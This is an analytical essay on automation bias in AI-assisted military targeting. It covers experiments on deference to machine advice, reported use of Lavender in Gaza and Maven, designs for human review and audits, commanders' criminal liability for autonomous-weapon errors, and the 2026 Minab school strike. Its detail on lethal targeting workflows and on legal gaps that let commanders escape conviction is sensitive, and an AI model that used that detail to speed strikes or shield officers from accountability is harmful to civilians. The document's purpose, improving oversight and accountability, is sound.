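Advice can sway moral judgements as well. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American cadets work with a robot or a human adviser for three months and then decide how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. Thirty of them (about 48%) changed their answer after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and the robot was as persuasive as the human. Of those 30, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended the opposite. The cadets were not checking targets, but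 an officer judging whether civilian harm is excessive could be just as easy to sway.

### Experts at their own work

Most of these participants were amateurs at the task. Medicine has better, though mixed, evidence on professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

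These results may be more relevant to targeting than those from West Point. The radiologists saw the suggestion before they answered, as an officer does when opening a proposal from a targeting support system, whereas the cadets had to answer first.

*From model failure to system harm* reports a smaller effect from a randomised study of 457 clinicians, in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations of the AI's output did not significantly reduce the loss. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers more encouraging evidence. It lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer and were trying to finish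 quickly. The few studies that did find the bias among experts working in their own field found much weaker evidence of it.

Professionals with a reason to care probably do better than the participants in Holbrook's experiments, but the radiologists, who had both expertise and the image in front of them, still often followed the machine when it was wrong. The evidence shows that the number of mistakes a military reviewer would catch depends heavily on how the army sets up the review, but it does not support a single figure.

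### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known claims about how people review targets in war concern Lavender, a targeting support system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to search databases for suspected fighters. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published accounts by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects and that the army knew roughly one in ten of these markings was wrong. One officer described spending about twenty seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

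The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It called its systems tools for analysts and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". They believe Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

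A rule that requires an examination does not show that officers carried one out, and the accounts of a few anonymous officers may not reflect the usual practice. Records of how long reviewers had each file open and how many they rejected could help settle the dispute.

If the officers' account is accurate, the check could have caught few mistakes, because it confirmed that the target was a man but not that he was a fighter, which was the point in doubt. Suppose that ten of every 100 proposals were wrong and that nine of those ten people were men. The check would stop one wrong attack and let nine through. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important decision came earlier, when a commander decided how much uncertainty to accept in a proposal.

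### More time

Extra time helps if it brings new information. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was about to change. But the participants in Holbrook's experiments could take as long as they liked over the final image and still made mistakes, because there was nothing more to find out. On the Vincennes, a few more minutes might have let somebody compare track numbers, but the captain believed he could lose his ship if he waited.

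In planned strikes, armies usually have time to spend more than twenty seconds reviewing each name. At twenty seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours of work. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, which a hundred analysts could finish in less than two weeks.

Armies are under pressure to work faster and with fewer people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, an American targeting support system, to do with 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, in which a strike hit a school in Minab, the system reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. An army could use some of the time saved to check targets more carefully, but it may prefer to attack more of them. Cutting staff also removes people who might have known something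 that was not in the target's file.

### Independent information

In both the Tornado and the Vincennes cases, someone nearby had information the crew lacked. The other Patriot units had the wider air picture, and the commander of the Sides had reached his own conclusion. To have a chance of separating wrong proposals from right ones, a reviewer needs a source other than the machine's display, such as a unit on the ground to telephone, last week's photographs or a different agency.

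Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. These measures reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But Holbrook's own participants recorded an answer before the robot gave its answer, and most still changed theirs when the robot disagreed. A stricter rule would stop the attack until somebody found another source if the reviewer's first answer differed from the machine's. The table applies both procedures to the 64 proposals, assuming a reviewer as accurate and as easily swayed as Holbrook's participants.

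| Procedure | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 45 | 19 | 30% |
| The reviewer answers, sees the machine's advice and may reconsider | 39.8 | 13.3 | 25% |
| Any disagreement stops the attack | 32.4 | 5.3 | 14% |

The stricter rule prevents eight more wrong attacks than letting the reviewer reconsider, but it also misses about seven more real targets. An army planning a strike on a building could accept missing those targets, but a ship's captain who thinks a missile is coming could not, because holding fire might kill the crew.

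### Training

Experience helped the radiologists, but even the best lost much of their accuracy. Hawley wants longer training that includes difficult and misleading cases, so that crews learn when to doubt the machine. After 2003, the US Army taught Patriot operators to question the system's classifications and added incidents like the two shootdowns to their exercises. Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in later tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script, and that the army moved operators to other jobs before they became really proficient.

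A simpler measure is to tell people that a machine can be wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings make people less likely to pick up an AI's bias. But warnings are not enough on their own, because Holbrook's robot told participants that it was fallible and most still deferred to it.

Training also has to keep people careful when the machine is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Airports partly address this with software that inserts pictures of fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and shows managers how many the screeners miss. An army could similarly insert false proposals into a reviewer's queue, provided that nobody could carry one out by mistake.

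### Watching for faults in the whole system

A reviewer who cannot tell whether a single proposal is wrong may still notice that something is wrong with the machine. If the drone's software usually flags 64 vehicles in 1,000 and one morning flags 150, a supervisor should ask why before anyone attacks. Santoro favours this kind of supervision.

Audits can find faults that do not change the totals. Suppose a separate team picks ten of the drone's proposals at random and investigates them thoroughly. If 30% of proposals are wrong, the team has a 97% chance of finding at least one mistake. If only 2% are wrong, the chance falls to 18%, so small audits are poor at exposing rare faults. People may also die before the team reports, unless it tests the software on proposals that nobody has acted on yet.

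Someone also has to act on warnings that a weapon makes mistakes. Hawley recalls reports that Patriot missiles had nearly hit friendly aircraft during the 1991 Gulf War, and later tests produced similar incidents. The army still kept using the automatic mode, and it reduced its crews' training and experience.

### A trial that could settle the question

Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They tested students on pictures of aircraft, and they recommend repeating the study with serving officers and other ranks, and studying whole teams.

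A decisive trial would use experienced targeting staff, the software they normally work with, and old cases in which investigators have since established what the target was. The organisers would randomly assign cases to different kinds of review. Some reviewers would see only the machine's evidence, while others could consult independent sources. Some would have twenty seconds and others ten minutes. The software would also run without a reviewer, for comparison. For each kind of review, the organisers would count how many wrong proposals and how many right ones it stopped.

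The trial would have to be large. To distinguish reviewers who catch half of the mistakes from reviewers who catch 30%, with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, each kind of review needs about 93 wrong proposals. If 30% of the software's proposals are wrong, each kind needs about 310 cases. If only 1% are wrong, each needs about 9,300, and even more because one reviewer's decisions tend to resemble each other. Experimenters usually keep trials smaller by making half of the advice wrong, but reviewers who see errors that often may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

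If staff given ten minutes and their own sources stopped most wrong proposals and few right ones, governments would have good reason to require those conditions before counting an approval as a check. If even these staff stopped only one wrong proposal in ten, approval would add little protection, and the people who chose the software and its settings would have to answer for nearly all its mistakes.

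## What a court must prove to convict a commander

A criminal court can punish the people who chose and deployed a weapon only if a prosecutor proves the mental element of a crime. The test for this varies between bodies of law. The International Criminal Court's is the strictest, and some military codes require little more than carelessness.

An invented case shows how much the choice of legal test matters. A commander wants to cut off an enemy brigade's fuel. She marks a 20-kilometre stretch of road and sends drones that search it for fuel trucks and attack without further approval. She knows from the drones' test report that 3% of their attacks hit the wrong object. One drone destroys a bus and kills eleven civilians. She did not want that, and nobody on her staff knew the bus was there.

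No one seems to have been prosecuted for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI targeting systems (Bo, 2025, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*). Lawyers have to infer the likely verdict in such a case from trials about snipers, militias and prison camps.

### Intent under the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. As Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains, the crime is directing the attack, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone died. But the prosecutor must prove that the accused intended civilians to be the target.

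Article 30 requires the accused to have acted "with intent and knowledge" unless the Statute provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". The commander did not mean to hit a bus, so the prosecutor would have to prove that she was aware it would happen in the ordinary course of events.

The court's judges have disagreed about how sure a person must be that a consequence will follow from their actions. Greipl (2023) traces the change in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*. In 2007, judges in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, accepted that seeing a risk and reconciling oneself to it was enough. Two years later, judges in another case rejected this and required "virtual certainty", and the court has since followed them. In the Katanga judgment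 of 2014, quoted in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020), the judges wrote that it must be "nigh on impossible" for the accused to imagine that the consequence will not occur. When the commander launches one drone, it has a 97% chance of hitting the right object, so she is clearly not guilty on this test.

A second commander might send the same drone down the same road because he hopes it will hit a bus. Greipl reports that most scholars would let a court convict a person who means to cause a result, even if he thinks he will probably fail. Only the second commander would then be a war criminal, although the odds and the deaths are the same in both cases. Criminal law commonly treats purpose this way, but here a conviction would depend on evidence of a hope that few officers would write down.

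The defence might also argue that the commander attacked only the fuel trucks, and that the drone's strike on the bus was not her act. Bo cites the lawyer Paola Gaeta, who thinks it is unclear whether a court can treat an attack caused by a system's failure as the act of the person using the system. The ICRC's view that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon would defeat this argument. No court has adopted or rejected that view for autonomous weapons.

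### A hundred launches

Commanders usually launch more than one drone. If each attack has a 3% chance of hitting the wrong object and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong hit in n attacks is 1 − 0.97ⁿ.

| Launches | Wrong hits to expect | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 100 | 3 | 95% |
| 152 | about 4.6 | 99% |
| 500 | 15 | more than 99.99% |

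A prosecutor could argue that a commander who orders 100 launches is aware that hits on the wrong targets "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Perhaps the commander is in a similar position to someone who plants a bomb in a crowded station, who intends to kill without knowing who will die.

At 100 launches the figures do not quite support this, because a one-in-twenty chance that nothing goes wrong is easy to imagine. A wrong hit also might not hurt a civilian, since the drone may strike a wreck, an empty trailer or an enemy tank. If only a third of the wrong hits strike civilian vehicles with people inside, the rate of such hits is 1% per attack, and the chance of at least one in 100 launches falls to 63%. The commander would need to order about 460 launches before that chance reached 99%.

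With enough launches, the prosecutor can show that some harm was nearly certain, but must then explain why the court should add the launches together. If the commander sends 500 drones under a single order, it is reasonable to treat them as one attack. If she decides each morning whether to send one more, she takes a 3% risk 500 times and is never nearly certain that the drone she is launching will cause harm. It would be odd for her guilt to depend on whether she signed one order or 500. The argument would also apply to any general whose artillery fires enough shells, since some are bound to land on houses.

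Even certainty might not be enough to convict. Bo reads a 2008 decision in the Katanga case as requiring direct intent for this crime, so the accused must have aimed at civilians. On that reading, the number of launches is irrelevant. Knowing about the 95% chance therefore does not amount to intent under the court's current case law. If the campaign were much larger, the prosecutor would have an argument but would probably not win a conviction.

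The total would be more useful to the prosecutor in a charge of launching a disproportionate attack. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause harm to civilians that is clearly excessive compared with the overall military advantage. Suppose the 100 launches destroy 97 fuel trucks and three buses, killing 33 passengers. If the fuel was about to carry an armoured brigade into a city, few judges would call those deaths clearly excessive. If the commander knew that most of the trucks were empty, judges might. The defence could still reply that this crime concerns incidental harm, such as blast that reaches people near a truck, and that a strike on a bus is not incidental harm.

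### Recklessness and the word "wilfully"

Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk of causing harm. Lawyers trained in continental Europe use a related idea, *dolus eventualis*, for someone who foresees that harm is possible and accepts it. Both ideas fit the commander better than intent does, because she knew her drones would sometimes hit the wrong target and sent them anyway.

Additional Protocol I makes attacking civilians a grave breach, one of the violations that states must prosecute, if the attacker acts "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. The ICRC's 1987 commentary interprets "wilfully" as covering recklessness as well as intent, but not ordinary negligence.

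The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a United Nations court, adopted this interpretation in 2003 when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo while its snipers and gunners killed civilians in queues, trams and markets. The trial judges held that "wilfully" "incorporates the concept of recklessness, whilst excluding mere negligence". They did not have to decide how large a risk makes an attack reckless, because they found that Galić's troops had attacked civilians deliberately. In 2006 the appeal judges raised his sentence from 20 years to life.

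Brian Cox, a former legal adviser in the US Army, doubts in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* that the wider interpretation, under which recklessness is enough to convict, has much authority. He points out that the ICRC, in its study of customary law, says international case law supports this standard but cites only one judgment, on the abuse of prisoners. The Galić judges themselves relied on the ICRC. Cox concludes that recklessness is enough for some war crimes under limited conditions, and warns that a general rule would make many accidents war crimes.

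Cox is right that the ICRC and the tribunal support each other more than either independently supports the rule. This weakens the claim that recklessness is enough everywhere under customary law. It weakens the reading of the Protocol less, because "wilfully" can naturally cover someone who fires into a street without caring who is there. But the International Criminal Court could not simply adopt that meaning, because Article 22 of its Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. The wider reading would mainly help prosecutors in the national courts of countries whose law follows the Protocol.

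The tribunal's appeal judges limited what counts as recklessness in 2004, in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. They held that a person who orders an attack must be aware of a substantial likelihood that a crime will follow. They wrote that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice" (quoted in Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*). A 3% risk from one launch is not a substantial likelihood in any ordinary sense, so here too the prosecutor would want the judges to consider all 100 launches together, which raises the risk to 95%.

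The risk must also be unjustified, which depends on what else the commander could have done. If her only alternative was to send pilots who hit the wrong object in 5% of their attacks, the drone was the more careful choice. If she had a newer drone with an error rate of 1% and left it in the hangar for no good reason, she accepted two extra wrong hits in every 100 attacks. The risk would be even harder to justify if she knew that buses used the road every hour and could have waited for night.

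Judges would have no agreed error rate to guide them. Bo asks whether a weapon becomes inherently indiscriminate when 50% or 70% of its attacks go wrong, and finds no consensus among governments. She adds that a test measures accuracy on a sample of data and may be a poor guide to accuracy in new conditions. The drone's 3% error rate might come from desert trials, and the rate could be 15% on a road full of buses and refrigerated lorries. A commander who knew of the difference in terrain would have more to explain than one who knew only the 3% figure.

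In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Bo argued that courts should accept recklessness and *dolus eventualis* in trials for attacks on civilians, because they better describe someone who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians. But she concluded that most people who work with autonomous weapons would not meet even this lower standard, because the technology changes what they can perceive and understand. The invented commander is unusually easy to prosecute because she read the report. An officer who knows only that the drone passed its tests may not be aware of any particular danger to buses. A rule based on what officers know also gives them a reason to avoid asking about a weapon's risks.

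The legal analysis changes if an operator could have stopped the drone. Suppose the operator recognised the bus over a video link ten seconds before impact and did nothing. The Asser Institute's *New publication Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes an article in which Bo considers a similar case, where a weapon programmed to attack a tank attacks a bus full of civilians instead. The operator knew almost for certain what would happen, so the mental element is easier to prove than usual. Conviction is still difficult because the operator failed to act, and according to Opinio Juris, the rule that treats such a failure as committing the crime seems to cover only crimes whose definition requires a particular result. The Protocol's version of the crime requires a death or serious injury and the Rome Statute's does not, so the operator might be easier to convict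 under the Protocol.

### From Yamashita to Bemba

Command responsibility makes a commander liable for failing to prevent or punish her subordinates' crimes. A court has to prove much less about her own state of mind, and carelessness can be enough.

The doctrine's best-known early case is the trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese general who commanded in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. His troops killed thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila. His lawyers argued that he had not ordered the killings and that American advances had cut him off from his forces. In December 1945 an American military commission convicted him of failing to control his troops, without clearly finding that he had known about the crimes. The US Supreme Court declined to intervene, and the army hanged him in February 1946. On its broadest reading, the case would make commanders guilty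 of crimes they had no means of learning about.

Later courts did not go that far. The Čelebići case concerned a prison camp of that name in Bosnia, where guards killed and tortured Serb detainees. In 1998 the Yugoslav tribunal convicted the camp's commander but acquitted a more senior figure who, despite his rank, had no real authority over the camp. The Guide to Humanitarian Law summarises the tribunal's test as effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent crimes or punish those who commit them.

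On appeal in 2001, the judges added that a superior "had reason to know" of crimes only if information available to him gave him notice of them. The information could be fairly general. A commander who heard that some of his soldiers were violent, or had been drinking before a mission, might have been required to look further. A test report that gives a 3% error rate is a similar warning, which may be why command responsibility looks so promising for autonomous weapons.

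Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets one test for military commanders and another for other superiors. A military commander is liable if she "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" that her forces were committing crimes or were about to. This is close to a negligence standard. For other superiors, such as a minister or a company manager, the prosecutor must prove that they knew or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes. A colonel can therefore be convicted for carelessness that would not be enough to convict a civilian official.

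In both cases the superior must also have failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" within her power. The court's appeal judges interpreted this requirement narrowly in 2018, when they acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician who led his own militia. In 2002 and 2003 his troops murdered, raped and looted in the Central African Republic while he mostly stayed in Congo. The trial judges had sentenced him to 18 years. The appeal judges held, by three votes to two, that the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it was to investigate and punish soldiers in another country. The majority said that a commander need not take every measure a judge can think of afterwards, and that the trial judges should have identified what Bemba could realistically have done at the time. It also found that some of the crimes were outside the charges.

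The drone commander controlled the launches herself and could have stopped them with an order, so she could not rely on distance as Bemba did. If the only questions were what she should have known and what she could have done, a prosecutor would have a reasonable case against her.

### A machine as a subordinate

That case also fails because Article 28 applies to "crimes within the jurisdiction of the Court committed by forces" under the commander's control, and in the invented case nobody under her command has committed one. The drone cannot have intent or knowledge. The sergeant who launched it believed it would attack fuel trucks, and under Article 32 a mistake of fact excludes liability if it negates the mental element.

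A court cannot convict the commander when her drone kills the passengers, even though she had the error rate in writing. This is strange, because the court could have convicted her for failing to notice the signs if her soldiers had shot the same passengers at a roadblock after a week of similar killings.

Buchan and Tsagourias want to close this gap by treating the weapon as the subordinate. They write about autonomous cyber weapons, but their reasoning would apply to drones as well. A commander directs, limits and monitors such a weapon and can withdraw it, much as she does with soldiers who make their own decisions. Buchan and Tsagourias think command responsibility requires a wrongful act by the subordinate, such as an attack on civilians, but not a guilty mind, because it punishes the commander for neglecting her own duty. They point out that commanders may be liable without knowing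 which soldier committed a crime, and even when the soldier has an excuse such as mental illness.

Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects treating a weapon as a commander's subordinate. Effective control includes the power to discipline people or refer them to prosecutors, and a commander can't do either to a drone. Spadaro also distinguishes machines, which can never form the mental element of a crime, from soldiers with an excuse, who are rare exceptions. She thinks changing the doctrine to cover machines would in effect create a crime of negligence and widen an existing mismatch, in which commanders who failed to act are already held responsible for murders committed by others.

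Spadaro's reading of Article 28 is more convincing. A court that cannot name the soldier who shot a prisoner can still infer that some soldier meant to do it, but a drone has no intent for the court to infer. Buchan and Tsagourias's approach, which treats the wrongful act as sufficient, could also make a commander liable for a war crime if a drone mistook a bus for a fuel truck, even though a pilot who honestly made the same mistake would commit no crime and his commander would have none to answer for. They have a stronger point about the purpose of the doctrine, since neglecting a dangerous weapon can be as blameworthy as neglecting dangerous soldiers, but that is a reason to create a new offence rather than to treat the weapon as a soldier.

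A prosecutor could instead look for a human subordinate who did commit a crime. If a programmer under the commander's effective control secretly set the drones to attack buses, and the commander should have discovered it, Article 28 would apply to her in the ordinary way.

Spadaro also explains how a first mistake affects liability for later ones. The operator who launches the drone that hits the first bus may lack the required state of mind, in which case the commander is not liable either. Afterwards both know about the fault. The commander may then have to withdraw the drones until engineers have fixed it, and she risks conviction if she lets a subordinate keep using them. However, the subordinate must still commit a crime with the required state of mind. Suppose engineers find that the fault makes the drone attack one bus in every five it sees. An operator who launches it again is reckless,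 but it is far from virtually certain that the drone will hit a bus on the next flight. Where recklessness is enough, knowledge of the fault could therefore lead to convictions. At the International Criminal Court it probably would not, unless the fault was so severe that another wrong attack was practically inevitable.

Judges also disagree about causation, which makes the doctrine harder to apply. Article 28 requires that the crimes happened "as a result of" the commander's failure to exercise proper control. According to Buchan and Tsagourias, the judges in the Bemba case took different views of this requirement. One was that it is enough if the crimes would not have happened had the commander exercised proper control. Another was that there must be a high probability of this, and a third was that no causal link is needed at all. If the commander had grounded the drones, that bus would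 certainly have survived, but it is less clear what would have happened if she had ordered another round of tests.

### Dereliction of duty

The United States has joined neither the Rome Statute nor Additional Protocol I, so an American commander would most likely face a court-martial under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code of the American forces. Article 92 makes it an offence to disobey orders or regulations, or to be derelict in the performance of one's duties. For dereliction, the Manual for Courts-Martial requires the prosecutor to prove three things:

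1. The accused had a particular duty.
2. She knew of the duty, or reasonably should have known.
3. She failed to perform it, either wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency.

Neglect here means ordinary negligence, a lack of the care that a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances. The prosecutor does not have to prove that a subordinate committed a crime, that the commander intended to hurt anyone, or that anyone died. The maximum sentence for a negligent dereliction is three months' confinement, but since 2019 the Manual has allowed up to 18 months if it causes death or grievous bodily harm. A wilful dereliction that causes death can bring up to two years.

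The hard part is identifying the duty. Knowing about the 3% error rate is not a dereliction alone, especially if senior officials approved the drone with that rate. But suppose standing orders required the commander to have the road watched for two hours before each launch, and she skipped this because the aircraft was busy elsewhere. She had a duty, knew of it and did not perform it. The court-martial could convict her without deciding whether a 3% risk is acceptable in war. But her choice may have been reasonable if the aircraft was protecting a unit under fire.

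A duty can come from a treaty, a law, a regulation, an order or the customs of the service. The Pentagon's requirement that people use autonomous weapons "with appropriate care" might create such a duty, but a lawyer could dispute what it covers. Armies that want to enforce care should therefore write specific duties into their orders, such as reading the test report, checking for civilian traffic and stopping launches after the first wrong hit. A commander who avoids learning the error rate would then commit an offence by not reading the report, so ignorance would offer much less protection.

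Other armed forces have similar offences. Britain's Armed Forces Act 2006 makes it a crime to perform a duty negligently, punishable by up to two years in prison. American prosecutors can also charge involuntary manslaughter, which carries up to ten years, but they must prove culpable negligence, a more serious fault that includes disregard for the foreseeable consequences to others. They would also have to overcome the defence that a killing in the proper performance of a military duty is lawful.

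Dereliction is the easiest charge to prove, but it covers the least of what happened to the passengers. A conviction would record a failure to follow procedure, and eighteen months is a light sentence for recklessly killing eleven people. The armed forces also decide whether to bring the charge, and they may have approved the weapon themselves.

### Closing the largest gap

The table compares the routes, assuming that the commander knew only the 3% rate and wanted to destroy fuel trucks.

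| Charge | State of mind | What else the prosecutor must prove | Likely result for the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking civilians, Rome Statute | Intent that civilians be the object of the attack | That the strike counts as her attack | Acquittal |
| Disproportionate attack, Rome Statute | Knowledge that the attack would cause clearly excessive harm | That the harm counts as incidental | Acquittal, unless the trucks had little military value |
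| Attacking civilians, Protocol I | Intent or, on the wider reading, recklessness | Death or serious injury | Conviction possible if she had a safer option and no good reason to reject it |
| Command responsibility, Article 28 | She should have known | A crime by forces under her control, and her failure to act | Acquittal, because no subordinate committed a crime |
| Dereliction of duty, Article 92 | Negligence | A particular duty that she failed to perform | Conviction if she skipped a required check |

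Heller thinks people make too much of such acquittals. Soldiers also make honest mistakes without committing crimes, so he would worry about autonomous weapons only if they led to more unpunished deaths than soldiers do. Bo answers that governments should not accept the existing gap in accountability as inevitable, because people often use the word "mistake" for failures that run through a whole targeting system. She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, since armies lack good statistics on human error. Heller is right that an honest mistake should not become a crime merely because a machine made it. But the commander who leaves the safer drone in the hangar has chosen a risk rather than made an honest mistake, and she may escape serious punishment even if her choice was indefensible.

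The largest gap is that no settled offence covers a commander who knowingly takes an unjustified risk with civilians' lives. Such conduct falls between a deliberate attack on civilians and a breach of military duty. As Spadaro notes, failing to take feasible precautions in an attack is not in itself an international crime.

A new offence of recklessly failing to take feasible precautions, where civilians die as a result, would fill this gap. The prosecutor would have to prove that the commander knew of a serious risk, that she could have reduced it without giving up an important military advantage, and that the precaution would probably have prevented the deaths. The court would not have to treat a drone as a soldier or a 95% chance as an intention. The offence would also cover a commander who uses ordinary artillery in the same way. Bo expects the law to move towards liability for failures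 of supervision and for foreseeable risks.

Cox's warning about turning accidents into war crimes applies here too, and commanders might hold back from lawful attacks if they feared that judges would second-guess them. But the requirement that they knew of the risk protects them considerably. Judges would also have to assess a commander's choice on the information available at the time, as the Bemba appeal judges did.

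Governments could add the offence to the Rome Statute, but a change to its list of crimes binds only the member states that accept it. Parliaments could act sooner by adding the offence to their own military codes. They would still need specific orders about test reports and checks before launch, because a court cannot convict an officer of recklessness if he or she never learned of the risk. None of these charges, old or new, would succeed against a commander who had taken every feasible precaution.

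## The strike on the school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. People had selected the building as a target and approved the attack, although a recent satellite photograph would have shown them a schoolyard.

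By mid-September the Pentagon had published none of its findings. The known facts come mostly from satellite images, missile fragments, officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and a United Nations inquiry.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stands next to a compound of the naval arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building used to belong to the compound. According to Joseph Orenstein's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis published in Just Security in March, the Iranians fenced the building off from the base, took down the watchtowers and opened three public entrances between 2013 and 2016. They painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school had also been visible online for years.

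The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which gives American commanders information about possible targets, still listed the building as part of the base. The DIA oversees two target databases, an old one called MIDB and its delayed replacement, MARS. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, somebody had left a note that the site was a school, but the military missed the note.

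In July, CNN reported that both databases carried notices telling staff to update information on Iranian targets before using it. Yuan (2026) summarised the report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. Three people familiar with the matter told CNN that Pentagon leaders had pressed junior officers for more targets just before the war and for weeks afterwards. Analysts therefore began with the targets that most directly threatened American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. When the war began, the information on many lower-priority targets had still not been updated, and some of it was ten years old. Senior commanders disregarded the notices to save time and approved attacks on these targets.

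Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the DIA's entry to draw up coordinates for the school. According to Defense One (2026), planners then turn the target database into a war plan, and operations staff use the plan to write orders for units. American doctrine puts a military lawyer at each level to confirm that targets are lawful. Orenstein points out that a lawyer who relied on the DIA's classification would not have found the error.

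The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran gives a partly different explanation. It found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Both explanations could be true if planners thought he was somewhere on the base and mistook the school for one of its buildings. But they are hard to combine, because a strike on a senior commander would hardly have been a low priority. In both, the main failure was that nobody confirmed that the building was still military.

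### The missiles and the dead

American officials said the airstrikes across Iran began at 9.45 am local time, according to Amnesty International UK's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school*. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10.45, while Orenstein puts the strike between 10.00 and 10.45. He reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

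The weapons were Tomahawk missiles, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. Orenstein counts three missiles, but Bloomberg's later investigation counted two, according to a summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). After the first missile hit, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room.

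The school was probably not hit by a stray missile. Dawn's *Minab school strike violated humanitarian law* reports Amnesty's finding that guided weapons directly struck the school and 12 structures in the IRGC compound. The UN mission also rejected the idea that the Americans had hit the school by accident while attacking the base.

Counts of the dead vary.

- Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.
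- Shalev also reports a count by independent investigators of 157 dead, including 123 children.
- Orenstein gave a figure of at least 165 in March.
- More than a hundred legal experts, in a letter that Just Security published in the spring, cited Iranian officials for a figure of at least 175.

Xinhua's summary of the CNN report puts the death toll at nearly 200, well above the other counts. The two most detailed counts differ by one death.

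### What Maven contributed

The American military planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs. It combines information from many sources in one program, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) in May that more than 179 data feeds went into it. She said the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. One of those models was Anthropic's Claude.

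The first accounts played down the role of AI. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people for the error, and Orenstein noted that officials thought an AI mistake unlikely. Also in March, Defense One suggested that Maven had let targeting move faster than people could validate each step.

In September, Bloomberg published an investigation that cited officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review. According to Erfan, these officials said that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI contributed to the strike. Erfan's headline blames AI alone, which goes further than the findings he describes.

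The March and September accounts can both be right. The military classification does not seem to have come from Maven, since it was already in the DIA's records. But staff may have trusted the program to do work that analysts used to do, and so passed on an old error without looking for it. Orenstein raised this possibility in March, writing that AI might have given the outdated entry "a false aura of analytical confidence". That would be a form of automation bias. To confirm it, investigators would need to know what Maven displayed about the building and whether anybody opened the underlying record, neither of which is public.

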